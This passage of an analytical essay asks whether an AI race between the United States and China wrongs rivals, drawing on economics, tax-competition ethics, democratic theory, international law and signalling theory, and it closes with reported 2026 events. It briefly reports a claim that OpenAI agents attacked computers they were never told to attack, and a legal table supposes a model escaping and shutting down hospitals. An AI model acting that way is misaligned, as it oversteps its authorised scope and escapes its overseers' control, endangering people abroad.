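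Frank models this on a military arms race. Being poorer than a rival is unpleasant, but a country that is less well armed might lose its independence. Each country therefore spends more on weapons and less on its people, and neither becomes safer. In an AI race, capability is like the house and the safety margin is like the vacation. A safety test is valuable to a country whatever its rival does, but it doesn't improve the country's rank, so it is easy to give up.

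A country that falls behind in AI can lose something real, such as the secrecy of its messages, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the pressure as envy. Frank makes a similar point about housing. A family that spends less on it than its community does may have to send its children to worse schools. He proposes a tax, which he says no more endorses envy than a fee on pollution endorses pollution. But Frank's theory fits AI only in part, because a model that finds a new drug is valuable even if every other country has one. A correction should reduce the haste while preserving as much of the progress as possible.

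In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) adds that preventing one harm causes another. Restraining a factory to protect its neighbors harms the factory, so he wrote that we must decide which harm to allow. In one of his cases, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and giving the doctor quiet meant fewer sweets for everyone else. If the United States slows its AI program to relieve the pressure on China, it likewise gives up medicines, profits and perhaps some of its defenses.

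Coase's best-known idea is that if bargaining were free and easy, the two parties would reach the same result whoever held the right at the start, and the right would only settle who pays. AI is poorly suited to such bargaining. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI push is worth $30 billion to the first country and costs its rival $20 billion and other countries $25 billion. The push does more harm than good, but the rival would pay at most $20 billion to stop it, which isn't enough. The other countries would have to contribute, and each would prefer to let the rest pay. It would also be hard to check that the first country had stopped.

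This view explains how reasonable governments can produce a bad result together, and it lets them discuss the problem without accusing each other. But a country cannot use it as an excuse after turning down a fair limit that its rival would keep and both could verify, because that limit was a workable way to correct the problem.

### When pressure becomes a wrong

Someone can accept most of this and still think that some pressure is wrong. People who think so usually point to pressure that a country could easily have avoided, that comes from an attempt to dominate, or that raises the risk of a catastrophe.

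Avoidable pressure is the simplest case. Suppose a government can use a new model to repair its hospitals' software either quietly or while boasting about the foreign systems the model could break into. The hospitals are equally safe either way, so the government can't defend the boast by appealing to the benefits of competition. But a country can always avoid putting pressure on others by doing nothing, so "avoidable" has to mean that the country would give up little compared with the danger it would prevent. The country will be tempted to overestimate how much it would give up.

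The loser of an ordinary contest can still run its own affairs and try again, but a country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to dictate to everyone else. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. If this applies to countries, a rival has a right not to end up at the leader's mercy, even though it has no right to keep up.

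Americans who want a decisive lead can reply that they are defending themselves, since China might otherwise get one. Self-defense would justify a lead large enough to resist Chinese orders, but not one large enough to give China orders. These two aims are hard to tell apart in practice. Official talk of "dominance," like that in the American AI Action Plan, is some evidence of the more ambitious aim, although politicians also use such words to please voters.

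The argument from catastrophic risk doesn't depend on knowing a government's intentions. Mill thought a passer-by could seize a man who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing it. If the bridge was only possibly dangerous, though, the man should be warned and left to decide, because only he could judge whether crossing was worth the risk. An AI race exposes people to risk without asking them, including many who have nothing to gain from the race.

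One objection is that we impose risks on each other all the time without wronging anyone. Every driver might kill a pedestrian, yet we don't think driving wrongs everyone on the pavement. But drivers follow common rules, carry insurance and impose a very small risk, mostly on people who also benefit from cars. None of this would be true of a race with anything like the 15% chance of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assumed.

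A better objection is that nobody knows how large the risk is. It may be tiny, and a push by a careful country may even reduce it by keeping a reckless one from winning. In either case, the risk doesn't make the push wrong. But a government that claims its push lowers the total risk should be able to show why. Saying that it is the careful one isn't enough, since its rival will say the same.

Of the three grounds for calling the pressure a wrong, catastrophic risk seems to be the best. It doesn't imply that any country has a right to its rank, and it explains why both the rival and people outside the race can complain.

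### Tax competition

Philosophers have analyzed a similar problem in more detail: tax competition, in which governments set their tax rates or rules to attract money from abroad. *Tax Competition and Global Background Justice* (Dietsch and Rixen, 2014) reports that the average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 50% in 1975 to 25.7% in 2010. These countries kept their corporate tax revenue stable by taxing a broader range of profits, but the tax burden shifted from capital toward workers and consumers. Many poorer countries couldn't broaden their taxes in the same way and lost revenue.

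Every government could still legally set its own tax rates, but many could no longer get the budget or the redistribution that their voters wanted. Dietsch and Rixen conclude that tax competition erodes countries' power to govern themselves. They also answer the objection that each government chose its own tax cuts. They write that the pressure consists entirely of the competitors' own acts, but no single country can remove it, so in that sense competition compels each of them.

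They treat two practices differently. A country that lets companies move profits there on paper, while the real business stays elsewhere, is "poaching." They compare these companies to people who exercise in an expensive health club with a cheap club's membership card. They would forbid this outright. A country that persuades companies to move their actual business is "luring," which is wrong only if it fails a test of intent and a test of effect:

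1. **Intent.** Would the country adopt the policy even if it attracted no money from abroad? If so, the policy is legitimate.
2. **Effect.** If not, does the policy reduce countries' overall ability to run their own tax systems? If it does, it should be prohibited.

| | Good effect overall | Bad effect overall |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted for domestic reasons** | Allowed: a country builds infrastructure for its own people, and other countries benefit | Allowed: England cuts taxes because its voters want a smaller state, and Sweden loses investment |
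| **Adopted to attract foreign money** | Allowed: Belgium builds a technology cluster, and its neighbors build their own | Prohibited: Ireland keeps corporate taxes low to draw in foreign companies |

Either test alone would forbid too much. A test of effect would stop England from choosing a small state, and a test of intent would stop Belgium from starting a race to the top.

The test faces serious objections. Cassee, in *International tax competition and justice*, doubts that anyone can identify a parliament's intention when some members want low taxes on principle and others want foreign capital. Applying the test only to new policies would protect countries that cut their taxes before it took effect, but applying it to old ones too would require judges to work out what each country's tax law would be if nobody had ever considered foreign capital.

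Cassee's main objection is that the test restrains countries that are only reacting to others. A country that dislikes taxes on principle may cut its rates, but its neighbor may not do the same to keep companies from leaving. He compares this to a rule that lets people play music as loudly as they like but forbids anyone to turn up the volume to drown out a neighbor. People who love loud music would get their way, and people who prefer quiet couldn't have it or hear their own stereos. He would set minimum tax rates for all countries, whatever their motives.

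Risse and Meyer argue in *Tax Competition and Global Interdependence* that no country is simply entitled to the baseline income, the income it would have without unfair competition, because its wealth depends on other countries recognizing its property laws and trading with it. They also defend Singapore, arguing that it lacks a large country's economies of scale and military strength, and that attracting foreign companies is one of the few advantages of being small. Dietsch and Rixen reply that their account is only one part of a theory of global justice, and that other parts may modify it.

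### When the stake is safety

The test of intent gives odd results when applied to AI. OpenAI would have released ChatGPT even if China had no AI companies, so the release passes. A Chinese program to catch up with ChatGPT fails, because Beijing wouldn't have started it without the foreign model. The country that reacts gets the blame, as Cassee feared. Nearly all defense policy fails too, since a country with no possible enemies wouldn't need any.

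The effect on self-government is probably weaker in AI than in taxation. Sweden loses revenue when companies leave, whatever its parliament decides. A Chinese safety test still works if Chinese regulators keep it, though China may lose some of its standing in the race by doing so. A rival that complains only of lost self-government therefore has a weaker case than Sweden, unless the first country's lead lets it interfere in the rival's affairs.

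The danger to human life strengthens the case for calling the pressure a wrong. Dietsch and Rixen let England cut its taxes because a preference for a small state deserves respect, even though the cut costs Sweden something. A preference for taking risks deserves respect only while the risk falls on the people who hold that preference. If English laboratories might cause a disaster in Sweden, it doesn't matter much whether they were trying to overtake Swedish ones or were simply enthusiastic about the technology. "Allowed" is therefore no longer correct for every case in the top right box of the table.

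Disputes over AI would also need to be judged earlier than disputes over tax. Dietsch and Rixen want an international body to settle tax disputes partly by looking at effects that have already occurred, such as companies that have moved. That is sensible for taxes, because a country can recover lost revenue later, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to bring a complaint.

Cassee's solution applies to AI better than Dietsch and Rixen's test does. A common minimum safety standard would bind both countries, regardless of which one started the race or what either intended. Economists expect minimum tax rates to also ease the pressure on countries whose rates are above the minimum, and a safety standard might do the same for developers who want to test more than the rules require. A safety standard would be harder to enforce than a minimum tax rate, because a government publishes its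 tax rates but can hide a laboratory's shortcuts.

### Does being affected earn a say?

Even if pressure wrongs nobody, the people it endangers might deserve some influence over the decision that causes it. In democratic theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces the idea with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The weather improves in some countries and worsens in others, but only Americans have any legal way to stop him.

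Robert Goodin took the all-affected principle to its limit in a 2007 paper, whose argument Lagerspetz (2015) reconstructs in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Suppose one option would affect only Anna and the other only Ben. If only people whom the decision actually affects may take part, we can't know who they are until someone has decided. We should therefore include everyone whom any option might affect. But a government can spend any dollar in countless other ways, each affecting different people. Goodin accepted the conclusion that, in principle, almost every person on Earth should have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

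Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, the American decision that made a Chinese laboratory hurry clearly affects people who live near the laboratory. It also affects everyone else, which for Lagerspetz defeats the principle's purpose of finding where a democracy's boundaries should lie. Goodin thinks that including too many people does no damage, since voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that people also vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas of their interests. With AI the problem would be worse, because rival countries have a strong interest in slowing each other down.

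Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, shows how one might keep a principle that can't be applied directly. Utilitarians can't calculate the consequences of every act, but they can use their ideal to judge simpler rules. Lagerspetz doubts that this approach works here. Even if the whole world can't vote on American AI policy, Americans alone aren't necessarily the next best group to decide it.

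Others have narrowed the principle. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would count only foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to make. This still covers induced effects, but only those the first country could foresee. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would give more weight to people whom a decision affects more. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the claim to essential interests in self-development and self-determination.

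Some limit of this last kind is necessary, because losing a competition also affects people. A failed candidate cares more than almost anyone about who passes an examination, but nobody thinks she should vote on the results. A Chinese company that expects to lose customers to OpenAI is likewise affected without having earned a say. People who might die in an accident have a much better claim to one. If the accident could be global, nearly everyone is in danger and so has that claim. Goodin's principle looks absurdly broad when applied to an ordinary budget, but here its breadth matches the range of people at risk.

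Foreigners could have a say without having a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak in a public forum or a duty on officials to review how their decisions affect other people. These suit AI better, partly because it is unclear who would cast a foreigner's vote. The Chinese government would claim to speak for its citizens, but it also wants to catch up with American companies, and it makes the decisions about Chinese safety tests. If an American agency had to publish its estimate of how a new program would affect testing abroad, people in Shanghai or São Paulo could challenge the estimate, even though their governments would have no veto.

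## Does international law count induced pressure as cross-border harm?

A rival that sued over race pressure would face a rule that favors the country accused of creating it. In the 1980s the United States justified its campaign against Nicaragua's revolutionary government partly by arguing that Nicaragua's military buildup was excessive and showed aggressive intent. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, refused to judge whether the buildup was excessive. It held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the rule, by treaty or otherwise, and that this principle is "valid for all States without exception."

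If a country may arm as heavily as it likes, even if this alarms its neighbors, it can hardly need their permission to train a language model. The same rule protects the rival's AI program, and it leaves no legal basis for Metternich's claim to supervise neighboring states.

The judgment also helps governments that restrict trade. The Court said that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or another legal obligation requires it to continue. Customary law, the unwritten law that states follow because they regard it as binding, therefore doesn't oblige Washington to sell chips to China. In this case, the United States had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua in 1956, and the Court found that some American economic pressure undermined it.

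States can also agree to limit their freedom to arm, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. The Court saw nothing to stop a state from binding itself even on a domestic matter such as holding free elections. But the state must intend to bind itself legally. Nicaragua's new leaders had promised elections in 1979, and the Court treated this as a political pledge rather than a legal commitment. Any understanding on AI that Washington and Beijing announce raises the same question of whether they meant it to be legally binding.

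### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A country's freedom on its own territory has limits, though. Fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged property across the border in Washington State, and in 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice traced the modern duty to prevent environmental harm back to this case.

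The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives the most detailed statement of the duty in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but they never became a treaty, so they don't bind states by themselves. The basic duty to prevent environmental harm still binds states because it is part of customary law.

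Much of the text fits AI well. It applies to lawful activities, so nobody has to show that training a model is illegal. It covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm. Risk depends on what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government can't excuse itself by saying it believed the lowest available estimate.

The duty requires due diligence, so a state must take reasonable care but doesn't have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. This includes overseeing private companies. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it hadn't regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

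A state also can't always use the limits of its own laws as a defense. In the *Alabama* arbitration after the American Civil War, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to amend laws that were too weak. This could matter for the American order of June 2026, which rules out mandatory licensing of frontier models. If a dangerous model harmed people abroad, the United States couldn't defend itself just by saying it had no legal power to stop the release.

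### Where race pressure drops out

Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences." The Commission left out harm that states cause through monetary, socio-economic or similar policies because it wanted to keep the subject manageable, not because it found such harm acceptable.

The commentary then gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which can fall under the articles because its explosives might blow up by accident. The danger that someone will use the weapons in war falls outside the articles, because stockpiling doesn't entail that use. A neighbor's alarmed response to the stockpile is more remote still, because it depends on the neighbor's own decision. If an American data center frightens Chinese officials into dropping a safety test, its physical link to an accident in a Chinese laboratory is no stronger than the stockpile's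 link to the neighbor's response.

Even an ordinary AI accident may not clearly fall under the Commission's rules. The Commission required the harm to come from a physical quality of the activity itself, and whether software has one is debatable. A model that disables a hospital's ventilators has physical effects, but the danger comes from its code rather than from the building that houses it. Other rules may cover such accidents. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court recognized a broader duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. An article in Just Security says that states arguably have a duty of due diligence over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, compares AI risk to ecological risk because both can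 cross borders, accumulate and become irreversible, but notes that AI's autonomy adds a difficulty.

If we assume that AI accidents are covered, the results look like this:

| What happens | Who answers for it under the duty of prevention |
|---|---|
| An American model escapes and shuts down hospitals in China | The United States, if it failed to take reasonable care over its developers |
| A Chinese laboratory shortens its tests after an American announcement, and its model shuts down hospitals in Brazil | China, if it failed to take reasonable care; the American announcement doesn't make the United States answerable |
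| The same model shuts down hospitals only in China | Nobody, because the harm didn't cross a border |
| China loses customers or standing to the United States | Nobody, because the loss isn't a physical consequence |

The companies' conduct doesn't automatically count as the state's. As the climate opinion explains, a state answers for its own failure to regulate them.

In the worked example above, A's push and B's response raise the chance that A's AI causes a catastrophe from 24% to 28%, and the chance that B's does from 8% to 12%. The duty of prevention concerns each country's care over its own AI, so only B would have to answer for a catastrophe caused by B's AI, even though the chance of one would have stayed at 8% without A's push.

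### Aid, orders and coercion

The International Law Commission also finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They set out what follows when a state breaks international law, and they start from the principle that each state is responsible for its own conduct.

A state can sometimes be responsible for harm that comes through another state's decision. In *Soering* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would break its own human rights obligations by extraditing a man to a country where he was likely to suffer inhuman treatment. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters, although another state had laid them. In both cases, the state already had a duty to guard against the danger, but nobody has yet identified a similar duty to keep a rival from rushing its AI program.

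The Commission also recognized situations in which one state is responsible for another's breach. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly aids a breach, intends to make it easier, and would itself be breaking the law by committing the same act. DeepSeek may have learned something useful from OpenAI's o1, but the American government didn't intend to help China neglect safety. Article 17 covers a state that directs and controls another's unlawful act, and the Commission specified that "mere influence or concern" isn't control. A state that incites another to break the law generally isn't responsible for the breach either, so a state that would rather its rival stayed careful has an even stronger defense.

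Article 18, on coercion, looks more promising because it can cover serious economic pressure. Beijing has called American chip rules "economic coercion," but the legal definition is much narrower. The pressure must leave a state "no effective choice" but to commit the unlawful act. Pressure that only makes the law harder or more expensive to obey doesn't qualify. American chip controls may give China a reason to cut corners, but they don't force it to drop any safety test.

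The Commission's example shows that coercion can be difficult to establish. During the First World War, Romania destroyed an American company's oil facilities as the German army approached. The United States claimed that Britain had compelled Romania to do it. Britain replied that it had offered only "persuasion and good counsel." Both governments accepted that a state is responsible for what it coerces another state to do, but they disputed whether Britain had coerced Romania.

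Under all these rules, the act that the first country helped with, controlled or coerced must also be unlawful. An unwise decision to drop a safety test is unlawful only if it violates a treaty or falls below the care that a state owes to people abroad.

### Could the rival plead necessity?

Suppose Brazil brings a claim against China over the hospitals, and China replies that it had to hurry because of the American lead. Article 25 sometimes lets a state escape responsibility for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

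A plea of necessity would probably fail. The peril must be established objectively, so a mistaken fear, like that of a missile gap in the 1950s, wouldn't be enough. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if it is certain to arrive. The state must also have had no other lawful way to protect itself, even a more costly or less convenient one, and a country that falls behind in AI usually has several. Finally, the state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the countries to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. A government that risked a global catastrophe would find this last condition particularly hard to meet.

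A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube but later abandoned the work, citing necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, partly because Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The United States and China have each put pressure on the other for years, so both would struggle to show that they had contributed little to the race. A country that joined the race late might meet this condition but still fail the others.

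The International Law Commission had reason to be strict about pleas of necessity, because Germany had used one to justify invading Belgium in 1914. Its chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law." Even if a rival's plea succeeded, the first country wouldn't become responsible instead. The plea would excuse the rival only while the emergency lasted, and the rival might still owe compensation.

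### What the climate opinion adds

Under Article 31, a state that breaks international law must repair the injury it causes. It isn't enough that the injury wouldn't have happened without the breach. Tribunals also ask whether the injury was direct or foreseeable, whether officials caused it deliberately, or whether the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The Commission's commentary cites Hart and Honoré, whose account of intervening choices raised the same difficulties in ethics. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) applies a similar distinction between factual and legal causation to cyber operations that use AI.

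The victim also has to take reasonable steps to limit its own harm. Suppose a treaty made some form of race pressure unlawful, and a rival responded by dropping a safety test it could easily have kept. If an accident followed, the rival couldn't recover damages for the harm it could have avoided. A third country such as Brazil, which had no control over the test, wouldn't face that objection.

The climate opinion supports holding a state legally responsible for a harm that has many contributors. The Court rejected some governments' argument that climate damage was too diffuse for anyone to prove who caused it, and it also rejected other governments' argument that it should presume causation. A state seeking reparation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful act and its injury, but other causes don't automatically defeat the claim. A court can divide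 responsibility among several states, and an injured state can pursue one of them without pursuing the rest. Foster (2025) reads the opinion as outlining a way to prove causation.

The Court also said a state can be in breach without causing any damage, since damage matters only for reparation. A state must consider how its activities combine with those of others, even if each activity would be insignificant alone. Due diligence can require it to assess risks, take scientific findings into account, take precautions despite uncertainty and consult other states. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care it must take.

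If courts applied these principles to AI, two governments that each ran a small risk of catastrophe couldn't use each other's conduct as a defense. When the Court listed the factors that determine how much care a state owes, it included the state's capabilities but not competition. The United States and China would be held to a higher standard because of their capabilities.

The opinion is less helpful on race pressure. Every ton of carbon dioxide goes directly into the same atmosphere, and scientists can estimate each country's total emissions. An AI announcement adds to the danger only if another government reacts to it, and nobody has an inventory of such reactions. The opinion is also advisory and concerns the environment, where the duty to prevent harm was already well established.

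The closest parallel to race pressure is in the Court's remarks on fossil fuels. The Court said that a state might act unlawfully by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing exploration, if doing so meant failing to protect the climate. So economic policies aren't exempt when they lead to physical harm. Hongler and Cozac (2026), in *Assessing the Duty to Prevent Environmental Harm Through Tax Policies*, ask whether the duty also extends to tax policy. Customers abroad may burn much of the fuel that a country produces, so the harm can depend on other people's choices. But fuel is produced to be burned, whereas an American chatbot isn't built to make rivals neglect safety.

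The Court also thought notification and consultation particularly important when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. A similar duty for AI would cover a new military program that made other governments abandon a joint safety standard. The country starting the program would have to notify and consult those governments beforehand, but they couldn't veto it.

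### Why subsidies are different

Trade law shows that states can, when they want to, regulate harm that passes through other people's decisions. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, a government subsidy to particular companies or industries is "actionable" if it has certain adverse effects on another member, such as injury to a domestic industry, lost sales or significantly lower prices. The injured country can ask the WTO to order the subsidizing government to withdraw the subsidy or remove its effects. It can also investigate and put an extra duty on the subsidized imports.

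In 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies encouraged farmers to grow more cotton, which lowered the world price and hurt Brazilian growers. WTO judges held the United States responsible for the price effect, even though farmers chose how much to plant and buyers chose what to pay. After Brazil won the right to retaliate, the United States negotiated, and in 2014 it paid $300 million to settle the dispute.

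Countries have agreed on much less about tax competition, so a government that loses revenue to a neighbor's low rates usually has no comparable claim. The two cases differ mainly in what states have agreed to, since the harm happens through private choices in both.

The WTO's subsidy rules cover part of the AI race. If China's chip funds helped its manufacturers sell chips cheaply abroad, another WTO member could complain about its own industry's lost sales. But it couldn't complain that the funds had pressured its regulators into dropping a safety test, because the rules protect commercial interests. The rules also apply to goods, whereas online access to an AI model is more likely to count as a service, for which the WTO has no equivalent subsidy rules. Governments can invoke national security exceptions to other trade rules, and since 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body to give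 a final ruling.

### What a treaty would have to add

Current law gives some protection against a foreign AI accident but almost none against race pressure itself. Even the protection against accidents is incomplete. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholars have worked out how to identify and prevent AI harms much better than how to assign liability and compensate victims, especially across borders.

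The simplest addition would be the common minimum safety standard suggested above, written as a duty each country owes the others. If a treaty required a three-month test and China cut it to three weeks, China would be in breach before any accident happened. The International Law Commission explains that a broken promise can be an injury in itself, and that states may make unconditional promises even when the damage from breaking them is distant or uncertain, such as promises not to fish in a closed season or exceed an emissions limit. Nobody would then need to prove what an American announcement had caused. The treaty could also expressly rule out a plea of necessity.

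A treaty that made the pressure itself unlawful would be harder to write. It could borrow the idea of adverse effects from trade law, but it would have to define which acts count and how to separate a rival's response to the pressure from what the rival would have done anyway. That separation would be hard to measure, because safety margins have no world price that economists can model, as cotton does. Each government would also have an incentive to blame its own shortcuts on the other.

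A court would also need jurisdiction to hear the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute, and China doesn't accept it either. The Court also won't decide a case that requires it to first rule on the conduct of a state that hasn't consented. Brazil, for example, might be unable to sue the United States for inducing a Chinese breach unless China took part. A treaty would need to provide its own tribunal or get both countries' consent in advance.

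Maroz (2026) considers a treaty on AI and international security premature while the risks are so uncertain, and proposes principles of responsible state behavior instead. These principles could have some legal effect because, under the climate opinion, non-binding standards can help determine how much care a state owes. But if the leading AI countries weakened their standards together, a court might come to expect less of each of them. A treaty with a fixed minimum would guard against that.

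## What can a country do to lower the pressure it puts on rivals?

A country can make its rivals feel less hurried without a treaty. It can share what it knows about safety, warn others about accidents, hold back a model or talk less about winning. These steps reassure a rival only if it believes they are sincere, and a government that plans to pull ahead while its rival relaxes also has good reason to sound peaceful.

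### When a rival should believe a peaceful gesture

Some states would return a rival's cooperation and others would exploit it, but outsiders can't tell which kind they face. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture is convincing only if a state that planned to exploit its rival wouldn't make it. His best-known example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose cuts to Soviet forces gave up means of attack that a hostile Soviet Union would have wanted to keep.

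Suppose, with invented figures, that China would gain 4 points if both countries slowed down, lose 6 if it slowed down while the United States raced on, and gain nothing if both kept racing. China should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that the United States will do the same is above 60%. If it puts that chance at 40%, it will keep racing, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown.

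The United States could try to change China's mind by pausing work on its next model. For each month of delay, a peaceful America loses 1 point and a predatory America loses 3, because it would have used the model to exploit its advantage. If the pause persuades China to slow down, a peaceful America gains 4 points and a predatory one gains 7.

- If the stop lasts less than about 2.3 months, either America would gain by making it work, so China has no reason to be convinced.
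- If it lasts between 2.3 and 4 months, only a peaceful America would find it worthwhile, so China can believe it.
- If it lasts more than four months, even a peaceful America would find it too expensive.

The sacrifice has to hurt a predatory state more than a peaceful one, and making it large isn't enough. If each month of a stop set back a predatory America and a peaceful America by the same 1 point, the predatory one would accept up to seven months and the peaceful one only four, so the predatory one could match any stop the peaceful one would accept.

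China doesn't need to be certain that America is peaceful, though. If a peaceful America would always make the gesture and a predatory one would make it less than 44% of the time, seeing it should raise China's estimate that America is peaceful from 40% to above 60%. But the gesture has to be visible to China. Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, doesn't reassure other countries, because a predatory state would also keep its best model to itself.

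### What the first country can change

A rival's willingness to take risks depends on how far behind it is, how bad losing would be and what it knows about the leader.

| Step | What it changes for the rival | Would a predatory state do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | The gap: the rival can stay careful and lose less ground | Quite possibly, since a foreign accident could hurt it too |
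| Warning about incidents | The uncertainty: the rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Yes, if a phone call is enough; less likely if it has to hand over evidence |
| Limiting use, for example in weapons | The stakes: coming second is less dangerous | It might promise to, but would resist inspection |
| Accepting verified limits on training | The gap, and the uncertainty about how it will grow | Not if the limits cost it its lead |
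| Talking less about victory | The stakes, if the rival believes the change | Yes, because words are cheap |

In the worked example above, B's safety was 0.6 after A's push. It would rise to 0.7 if A gave back half of the extra gap, and to 0.75 if A could halve B's enmity, for instance by making defeat less frightening. If B wrongly believed that A's safety was 0.4, B would cut its own to 0.5, and A could undo that cut by proving that its safety was really 0.6. Revealing its true safety level would backfire, though, if A were less careful than B thought.

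Sharing safety methods can also help a rival that doesn't trust the first country at all, because the rival's engineers can check whether a method works.

### A request from inside the laboratories

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

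More than 1,200 people signed, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a stop or even a pause. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

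The statement gave Beijing little evidence about Washington's intentions, because the employees who signed it gave up little by doing so and don't make American policy. But it did show that many of the people building American AI wanted limits on their own companies, and that is hard to explain as a plot against China.

American companies had also just faced real delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These delays set the companies back far more than signing a document would have. But they can't have done much to reassure China, because export controls exist to keep a technology away from foreigners, and a predatory America would have imposed them too.

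### Amodei's plan and Beijing's answer

Dario Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI agents had recently attacked computers nobody had told them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

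1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

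Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, wrote that their messages almost seemed coordinated and warned readers not to overlook the companies' financial and political interests.

Beijing had a more specific reason for suspicion, because Amodei promised that pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." He also urged Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to stop smugglers, and to keep Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony." It adds that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as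 if it were White House policy.

Three Chinese researchers gave fuller objections in interviews with the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang said Amodei admitted that he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure."

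Kydd's test explains why the plan failed to persuade them. A company that cared only about safety might propose it, but so might one that wanted to hold China back. Amodei may still have been sincere. He believes that an authoritarian lead in AI would be dangerous, so to him the chip controls and the slowdown both reduce risk. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China would hurry to prevent that advantage, pursuing it would undermine the slowdown.

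President Trump also rejected the warnings, but for the opposite reason. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews, he called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called them fearmongering to help America. Trump's complaint makes sense if China would ignore a slowdown, while Beijing's makes sense if everyone would obey it.

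### The Washington summit

The two governments were nevertheless preparing to talk, having agreed to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. They thought Washington feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A friendly gesture can therefore fail even when the rival believes it is sincere, because the rival may conclude that a little more effort will win the race.

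The weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, US and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. After the summit, each government announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

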